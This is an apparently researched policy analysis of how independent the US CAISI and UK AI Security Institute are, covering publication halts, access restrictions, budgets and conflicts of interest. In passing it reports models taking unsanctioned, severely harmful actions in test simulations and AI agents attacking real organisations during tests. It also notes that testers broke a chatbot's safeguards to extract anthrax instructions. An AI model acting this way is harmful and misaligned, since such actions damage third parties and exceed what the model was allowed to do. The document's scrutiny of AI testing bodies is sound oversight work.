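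The order does not mention CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only as the body through which the Commerce Secretary gives advice. It does not instruct anyone to stop publishing, but it makes the benchmarks classified and allows "nondisclosure requirements" to protect what developers supply. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with the public.

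These provisions would explain a halt to CAISI's publications on hacking better than a halt to all of its assessments. CAISI also studies whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the new benchmarks do not cover those risks.

The Congressional Research Service identified several gaps in the order. The order leaves it to officials to define a covered frontier model. Testing could miss dangers if that definition is too narrow, if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short. The order also relies on existing funds, so it's unclear who would pay for some of the new work.

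### How strong is the evidence for the halt?

The main source is the Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, which Hindustan Times reprinted. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that officials including Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. The article does not quote her confirming or denying the instruction.

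Several later accounts add less support for the Journal's account than they seem to. Two members of Congress wrote letters about the halt, but both cited the Journal. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, also reported that the administration had stopped CAISI's reports, but its two unnamed sources on CAISI's current role confirmed that testing and research were continuing, not that the reports had stopped. The Journal's account is still plausible, since the White House had a chance to deny it and CAISI seems to have published no model assessment between early May and mid-July.

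The Journal's sources suggested two motives, security and control. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing, and the administration had become alarmed by models such as Mythos that can carry out cyber-attacks. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memorandum from the same week as the order also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

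Both motives may have contributed. A short pause would make sense if officials did not want CAISI to publish hacking scores that the NSA was about to classify. But that reason weakened once the White House finished its framework in early August. If CAISI's reports remained on hold into November, as AP's account suggests, officials must have had some other reason or decided to make the pause permanent.

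### What CAISI published after the halt

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) overstates the change when it says that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed within a week. Both include results on hacking, the subject most likely to worry security officials.

The halt may have ended by then, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese models. An exception seems more likely, because Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of those models. AP's description may also fit the months after July better than the summer.

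Findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models did disappear. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing them. CAISI had covered the subject in its 2025 report on DeepSeek, but the aims it listed in its GLM-5.2 report were only to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and to compare it with earlier models.

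This omission is hard to explain as political editing in the administration's favour. The action plan had asked for findings on Chinese Communist Party talking points, and such findings would have supported the administration's warnings about Chinese AI. CAISI may have had too few staff to do the work in time.

In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. Models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the answers might have a harmful use. These are Scale's results, not a CAISI assessment, but they show that CAISI could still support public research on a sensitive subject.

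The halt changed very little for unreleased American models, because CAISI had published no report devoted to one since December 2024. That gap began before officials gave an order in June 2026, so the order did not cause it.

### An unpublished framework and questions from Congress

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The tests measure models' offensive hacking abilities, and officials were already discussing next steps (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy's lawsuit has so far revealed only basic facts about the framework.

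By then members of Congress had begun to object. Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had written to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Budd, 2026), though AP dated lawmakers' questions about CAISI's missing reports to August. Budd supported a role for the NSA and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

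On the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "clear public framework" would protect national security and give industry and allies more confidence (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

Ten days later, Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for the specific justification for three reported actions: removing Burns and Fall, removing material about the testing agreements, and blocking CAISI's reports. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by 1 September. In November, the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about CAISI.

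Groups that often disagree also wanted the framework released. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, signed a letter to Trump (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could disadvantage smaller developers.

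### Should CAISI publish less?

Publishing findings about a model's abilities may help attackers. Criminals can use a report that ranks models by hacking skill to choose a model. They can also learn from the GLM-5.2 report which hacking requests an open-weight model does not refuse. Findings about an unreleased American model could also show foreign governments how much progress its developer had made.

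These dangers justify leaving some details out of reports, but they are a weak argument for stopping all reports. In 2024 the institutes published success rates without revealing the attacks. UK AISI had published detailed results for Mythos Preview in April, so CAISI would have hidden little about that model from a foreign government by staying silent.

The NSA's involvement could improve the tests, because it knows a great deal about real cyber-attacks and can work with secrets that CAISI may not be able to use. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies in the framework might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. Officials could then learn more of what developers withhold, but gathering so much sensitive information in one place would also give hackers a tempting target.

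Closer ties to the White House might give CAISI more influence, which it badly needed. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, but that the results apparently had little effect on the decision. The people who shaped the decision were those the president listened to. Someone in regular contact with the White House might at least get officials there to read CAISI's results.

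The argument about funding is less convincing because Congress controls most of the money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Congress had given CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row. If CAISI stops publishing, Congress may be harder to persuade to increase that funding, since lawmakers such as Budd support CAISI partly for its public research.

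The main objection to secrecy is that nobody outside government can check the work, whereas readers could check the 2024 reports. When benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot see the questions or the scores, and they may not learn which models counted as covered. Developers would also face less public pressure to fix a weakness, and the government cannot make them take part.

Secrecy also makes political editing easier, which is what the critics in AP's report feared. Readers could notice if a published page disappeared, but not if officials cut a sentence before publication. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result. However, if the Journal's sources are right about the May announcement, White House officials were willing to take down something CAISI had already published.

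Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter leaves the executive to make decisions in secret and overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The framework's tests measure hacking, which supports his point.

An institute can advise the White House privately and still publish most of its results, so gaining more influence is not a reason for secrecy. The security argument supports withholding particular details, but not the whole framework or every assessment.

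### How independent is CAISI?

The five tests of independence introduced earlier cover who controls the head's job, the reporting line, the budget, publication and access. CAISI does poorly on most of them, although some of the evidence is uncertain.

The White House removed one director within days, so any successor knows that the job is insecure. Raman also runs a whole agency, so he cannot give CAISI his full attention. Congress has not established CAISI in law, which makes it easier for an administration to reorganise or close it, although the House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June to make it permanent.

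CAISI formally reports through NIST to the Commerce Secretary. Its informal reporting line to the White House is less certain because the evidence comes from two former officials cited by AP and an earlier story in The Information. AP did not name the White House office involved.

If the office was ONCD, its leadership has changed. On 19 November, Trump picked Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). She needs Senate confirmation before she can take over, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is running the office in the meantime (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*).

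Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's work on AI. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. CAISI staff who report to ONCD would therefore answer to the country's intelligence chief, who has no obvious reason to favour publication. But Clayton did not give the reported order to stop publishing, and could reverse it.

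A president cannot cut CAISI's regular funding as easily as he can remove its head, but its budget is still modest. Transformer put it at about $15 million in 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The science committee's bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment that would have provided that much.

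Publication is CAISI's weakest point. If the Journal's account is accurate, officials outside NIST could stop it from publishing without changing any law. The order may also limit what CAISI can say about hacking tests in future. Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, and the director may decide only what counts as a covered model.

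Developers can also still withdraw access, and the order may have made that easier. Before June, a developer that wanted to show it was cooperating with government testing would naturally have gone to CAISI. Now it can offer its model through the framework led by the security agencies, and may see less need to offer it to CAISI too.

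## How do relations between the US and the UK limit the British institute?

UK AISI mostly tests American products. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no other major developer. No British law compels a developer to hand over a model, and such a law might fail if the US government told the company to refuse.

Britain also depends on the US for computing power. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The British government is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI companies and hardware. This investment might eventually produce British models, but UK AISI would still need access to the American ones that the British public uses.

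### The 2024 memorandum and the allies

The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. According to the AI Security Institute, they agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research findings and access to models, and exchange expert staff. The developers did not sign it, so if Anthropic gives CAISI access to a model, the memorandum alone probably does not entitle CAISI to share that access with the British institute.

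In September 2025 AISI called its collaboration with CAISI "successful", but the two institutes appear to have published no joint report on an American model since 2024.

The memorandum has also lost value because CAISI has less influence than it did. Security agencies now lead American testing of models' hacking skills under Executive Order 14409, and White House officials are now involved in deciding who gets new models. UK AISI's agreement is with CAISI, a small Commerce Department centre that cannot overrule those agencies or officials.

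Britain has looked for other partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Other governments had become interested in UK AISI's methods after it tested Mythos Preview. Kendall insisted that this would not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the US.

Much of this cooperation takes place through a network of government institutes that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 it had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes fairly well what members share. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that UK AISI uses the network to exchange best practice, and the network's February post was about how to evaluate models. Members can publish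 advice on methods without American permission, but none of this gives them access to unreleased American models.

Two agreements between individual countries go further. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information about the capabilities of advanced models. In October Britain and Canada agreed to exchange more information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence, are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Governments may learn more this way, but the public probably won't, because British freedom-of-information law strongly protects material from security bodies and foreign governments.

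### The block on foreign nationals

The US government can quickly cut off foreign users' access to AI models. In June 2026 it made Anthropic stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

News reports differ on the terms. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, said the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing the models to "any foreign national". ITPro called the measure a temporary export restriction that in effect banned foreign users. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* said the administration had blocked the models over national security concerns and restored access after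 weeks of negotiations.

The difference matters for a testing institute because a ban based on nationality would cover a British researcher working in San Francisco, while one based on location might not. MeriTalk also described a ban on foreign nationals, so the stricter version is probably right.

The ban does not seem to have stopped UK AISI for long, if at all. A minister told the Lords in the same debate that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* says UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations. The institute's accident in July happened while it was testing Mythos 5.

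OpenAI soon faced pressure too. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A White House official later told CNBC that taking part was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". That may have been legally correct, but after the block on Anthropic, a company had good reason to treat such a request as an order.

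### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to UK AISI. The model has relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing its hacking-capable models. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. The Financial Times, which first reported the exclusion, said British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

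The US government may have been responsible. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. The Greek news site enikos.gr quoted this passage in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, its account of a Politico story. This coordination suggests that Anthropic could not freely choose its foreign testers.

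As eWeek pointed out, that still does not explain why UK AISI could test Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1. The accident in July may be part of the reason, since Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on them. But the Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar American organisations, so a general pause cannot be the whole explanation.

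British ministers said little in public. In the Commons on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the exclusion. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quoted Burnham as replying that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe. The Cabinet Office pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

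### De Zoete's letter

The fullest official account is in a September letter from Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had already complained to de Zoete, in a letter dated 7 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*), that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne's letter did not mention Mythos.

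De Zoete acknowledged that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the letter said that Anthropic "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the US had the model. It added that UK AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day and had long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers.

De Zoete also wrote that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra. He said its relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This careful wording leaves open the possibility that UK AISI cannot test some important models, and he did not promise that the institute will get the next one.

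The letter was unusual because it confirmed that a named model had not been tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer had asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September the government was willing to mention Astra, which UK AISI had tested, but it had been less open about Mythos 5.1 until a newspaper reported the exclusion.

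### The White House's request

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so the evidence for the request is fairly strong.

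The American official's first reason was that the US wanted to review the models and secure its own systems before sharing them with partners. The second, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason makes some sense. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, American officials may want to fix their own systems before more people can use the model. UK AISI's accident in July gave them another reason for caution. But the institute tests models and does not distribute them, so giving it access to a model is much less risky than releasing the model. Britain is also an intelligence ally, and its systems may contain the same flaws.

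The second reason is harder to assess, because UK AISI had received most of the year's other major models early.

| Model | Did UK AISI get it before release? | Who reported this |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes | UK AISI |
| Fable 5 | Yes | A minister, in the Lords |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | UK AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | UK AISI's director and OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests under way in October | The AI minister |

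The official could still be right despite this record, because US agencies could have tested each model first and still left time for British tests before the launch. If so, September's request made an existing practice more visible, and Mythos 5.1 was the exception because it launched before Britain's turn to test it. Outsiders cannot check this because nobody has published when each government received each model.

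A delay can weaken a test even if UK AISI eventually gets access. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before its planned launch, and the US government uses the full 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows before trusted partners get the model. UK AISI would then have 12 days before launch. By its own 2024 estimates, that is enough for automated tests and a report on them, but not for several weeks of expert red-teaming.

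It is also unclear how many models the request affected. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but other accounts of the Politico story name only Mythos 5.1.

The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request in its official reply. It said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. The story appeared at an awkward time for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days earlier. Burnham was promoting UK AISI at the United Nations and calling for "a single set of global principles and standards", while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

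### What happened next

On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said ministers had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Their talks included a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, hosted by the King, and meetings at the United Nations.

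In the announcement, Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the request Politico had reported was to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or whether the White House had withdrawn its request. The Indian Express, relaying Reuters, noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, which also made it hard to judge what they had regained.

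Later that month, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. On 30 November, Burnham gave it a larger diplomatic role by offering its expertise to other countries. He also said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it led the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The institute is also due to publish proposals for international standards, according to 10 Downing Street. Its help will be less valuable to other countries if it cannot test the leading American models.

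### Does this make the institute more cautious?

UK AISI has a reason to be careful about American companies even when they do not object to a finding. The White House can ask developers to hold back the next model, and Britain wants American support for its G20 plans. A report that embarrassed an American developer could harm both the institute's access and British diplomacy.

The best evidence that UK AISI is not so cautious is its critical report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The institute published it four days after Politico's story, although it could easily have waited until ministers had finished negotiating.

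The report is a limited test of the institute's independence, though, because much of the bad news was already public. Astra was on sale, and OpenAI had described the experiment in its system card. It would be a harder test if the White House wanted to keep a finding about an unreleased model secret. If UK AISI held back such a finding, the public would probably not know.

eWeek reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that this test does not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, but the loss of access meant that UK AISI did not have the model and could not check the result before the launch.

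## How independent is the UK institute of ministers and of the companies it tests?

UK AISI is an ordinary part of a government department. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects its directors' jobs, and ministers can change its remit or move it to another department without a vote. They have done both since 2025. Some British bodies have more protection. For example, MPs on the Treasury Committee can block the appointment or dismissal of the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts.

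### Under the same roof as the AI promoters

The reorganisation of July 2026 gave the Cabinet Office three jobs at once. According to the Cabinet Office, it took over the institute, the government's AI strategy and the task of getting the civil service to use more AI. It also got a new AI Taskforce, whose purpose includes unlocking economic growth. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

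This mixture already existed when the government founded the institute in 2023. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute would not take on the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the British AI industry. But that work stayed in DSIT, which also housed the institute, so one secretary of state was responsible for both.

For about a year, one person even did both jobs. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She split her time between the institute and Downing Street and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025). As adviser, she was supposed to help Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI. When she gave up both posts in September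 2026, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would remain at the institute as vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce on security.

Her double role gave the testers a direct route to the Prime Minister, which CAISI's staff lacked. It also made one of the institute's most senior people partly responsible for attracting the industry it tests.

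Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, has disagreed with ministers in public. Raconteur reported that he responded to the July reorganisation by warning that civil servants leave when faced with random restructuring. Hogarth has a career outside government as a technology investor, so he had less to lose by speaking out than an official would.

### From Safety to Security

The February 2025 name change shows how much control ministers have over the institute's work. Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Commons science committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He left those subjects to other DSIT programmes on discrimination and AI assurance. The government has since abolished DSIT, and the Cabinet Office did not mention either programme when it listed where the department's work would go.

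Most of the institute's existing work continued. Kyle kept its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and the danger that AI systems might cause harm without any malicious user. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also kept studying AI's social effects. Beaumont reported that in 2025 it published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. The new name therefore makes the change sound bigger than it was, though anyone worried about discrimination by AI systems lost a possible source of government evidence.

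The government called the change a "reset", and Kyle argued that it matched what the public expected of such a body. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more critical. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* presented the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and security uses of advanced AI, and argued that these systems bring security risks of their own, including cyber vulnerabilities. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess scientific capabilities that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

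In the same letter, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The instruction was sensible. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's money, so they should have a say in which risks it studies. The founding paper from DSIT had promised "publicly accountable evaluations", and in Britain a department is normally accountable through its minister. The institute's independence would be at risk if a minister also tried to influence its results, but no public evidence shows that one has.

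### The directors

The institute has had three leaders, and neither change appears to have followed a dispute over a finding. Oliver Ilott, the first director, left for a promotion within DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

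As the Prime Minister's AI adviser under the last Conservative government, De Zoete led the work of setting up the institute. He also sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Before that he was a special adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. In March 2026 a Labour government brought him back as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

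His party background makes it unlikely that Labour chose him for political loyalty. His last job is a better reason for concern, because he was advising the government on AI investment five months before he took charge of testing AI companies' products. His colleague Nate Burnikell, by contrast, is a career civil servant who worked on safety in the taskforce that became the institute and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

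The government has explained some AI appointments in detail, but there appears to be no similar public account of de Zoete's selection. For example, Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies, published an account of how it chose its managing partner, Suzanne Ashman. More than 60 people applied, and ministers took no part in the decision because it was a civil service post, according to the unit's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026).

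### The budget

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and what it called "long-term resourcing commitments". That October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers and the Treasury set these sums, subject to Parliament's approval, and no law guarantees the institute a minimum.

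So far the institute has not lost funding for publishing bad news. Its budget increase came less than three months after it admitted that its test had gone wrong, and a month after its critical post on GPT-6 Astra. But this is weak evidence of independence, because alarming findings about AI make a good case for giving the testers more money. A finding that embarrassed the government, for instance about a model that a department had just bought, would put the budget at greater risk.

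### Who approves publication?

The institute does not appear to have published a rule on who approves its reports. Its directors are civil servants, so they would normally have to follow a minister's decision not to publish a report. The best evidence of its independence is therefore what it has published.

That evidence is fairly encouraging. The letter that Burnham asked the institute to publish in November 2026 warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham had the letter released the day after it was dated and read part of it to MPs. However, he was about to ask other countries for an agreement on AI safety, and the warning helped him make his case.

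Ministers can also influence how the public hears a result without changing it. In its press release launching the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the UK government praised "huge strides" in safeguards. It acknowledged in the same sentence that testers could still get past them in every system, but Narayan's quote further down left this out. The government also said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", so the institute's experts are free to measure a danger but would find it awkward to call for a law against it.

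The press sometimes agrees to withhold information too. In 2026 the institute's staff let New York Times reporters watch them break a chatbot's safeguards and get it to explain how to make anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot for security reasons, according to *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of Satariano and Mozur's article. Naming it might have led criminals to a chatbot with weak safeguards, but withholding the name also spared its developer some bad publicity.

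### Deals with the companies it tests

On the day Kyle renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic. A single DSIT press release covered both. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to exploring how Claude could improve public services and promised to "continue to work closely with the UK AI Security Institute" on evaluating AI capabilities.

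The government signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 that covers investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services. It also has a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere. Beaumont wrote that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere "all include commitments to work with AISI". He also wrote that the institute's partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared access to data, joint publications, and research on how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

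Investment is another tie between the government and AI companies. Raconteur reported that Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic companies such as Isomorphic Labs, an offshoot of Google DeepMind. The Cabinet Office now shares responsibility for the fund with the business department.

These agreements create a conflict of interest for ministers, and the institute works for them. If the institute found a serious flaw in Claude while another part of the Cabinet Office was preparing to put Claude on a government website, publishing the flaw would embarrass the minister who approved the project and could upset a company that the government hopes will invest. The testers would know about the project, so they might feel pressure to keep quiet even if nobody asked them to.

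The memoranda could also help the institute. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to cooperate with the government's testers, and the testers can cite a written commitment when a company hesitates. But Anthropic had promised close cooperation and still kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026.

Readers should not treat a paper that the institute co-writes with a developer as an independent test, because the developer has a say in what it contains. The institute also says that its access to companies lets its staff support the companies' "safety-related decisions". That makes the staff partly advisers, who may find it harder to criticise a decision they helped to make.

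The government answers that safety and growth depend on each other. Kyle wrote that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities unless it reduced the risks. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that seizing those opportunities required confidence in the technology. Narayan had argued in December 2025 that working directly with developers lets the institute find flaws and get them fixed before a system is widely used.

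This is a good argument for doing both jobs, but it doesn't cover what happens when they conflict. Safety and commerce both benefit when a developer quietly fixes a fault before launch. But if the developer can't fix the fault or won't admit it, ministers have to choose between the two, and they have not published any rule for doing so. The institute's record is somewhat reassuring, since it has reported serious problems with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after the government signed its deals with them.

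### Staff who come from developers, and where they go next

Several of the institute's leaders used to work for the companies it tests. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Staff who used to work at a developer may have friends there, share its view of which risks matter, or still own its shares. Those who hope to go back may not want to offend a future employer. This concern is weaker for testers, because developers hire red-teamers to find flaws, so a tester would gain little by pretending to find none. An official who negotiates access or edits reports might gain more by being agreeable.

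The government has published the conflict-of-interest rules that the chair, Hogarth, agreed with DSIT's most senior official. They took effect when he was appointed in June 2023, and the first restricts the investments he can hold. The government's declaration also lists his outside interests, which include the investment firm Plural and several technology companies. General civil service rules cover people who leave. For up to two years after leaving, many officials need permission to take an outside job, and the department can make them wait before starting or stop them lobbying their former colleagues.

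The institute does not appear to publish figures on how many staff go back to developers. Some recent leavers chose research or charity work instead. Antony Declercq, its former head of institutional strategy, moved to the research organisation RAND, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. The Cooperative AI Foundation hired a senior member of the institute's strategy staff as chief executive, according to its *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Two examples cannot show a pattern, and neither person was mainly a technical tester, the kind of employee a developer would most want.

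The strongest argument for hiring from developers is that few other people know how to do the work. People who helped build a frontier model know which tests companies run and where weaknesses are likely. If the institute refused to hire them, it would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more flaws.

Satariano and Mozur report that the institute also hires from universities and the intelligence agencies, and that Xander Davies joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Having staff declare shareholdings and keeping them away from tests of a recent employer's models would also reduce the conflict of interest, with little downside. The institute may already do this, but it has said little about it in public.

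### Where legislation stands

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. This would have given both developers and ministers less control over the institute. As part of the preparation, Declercq led work there on how to design a regulator for AI security. But the bill never appeared, and peers have complained about its absence, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

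The incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, revived the issue. Narayan's update to MPs on 7 September described those incidents, including the institute's own, but did not list a bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, citing the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights. In an October speech, Narayan said the government was "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

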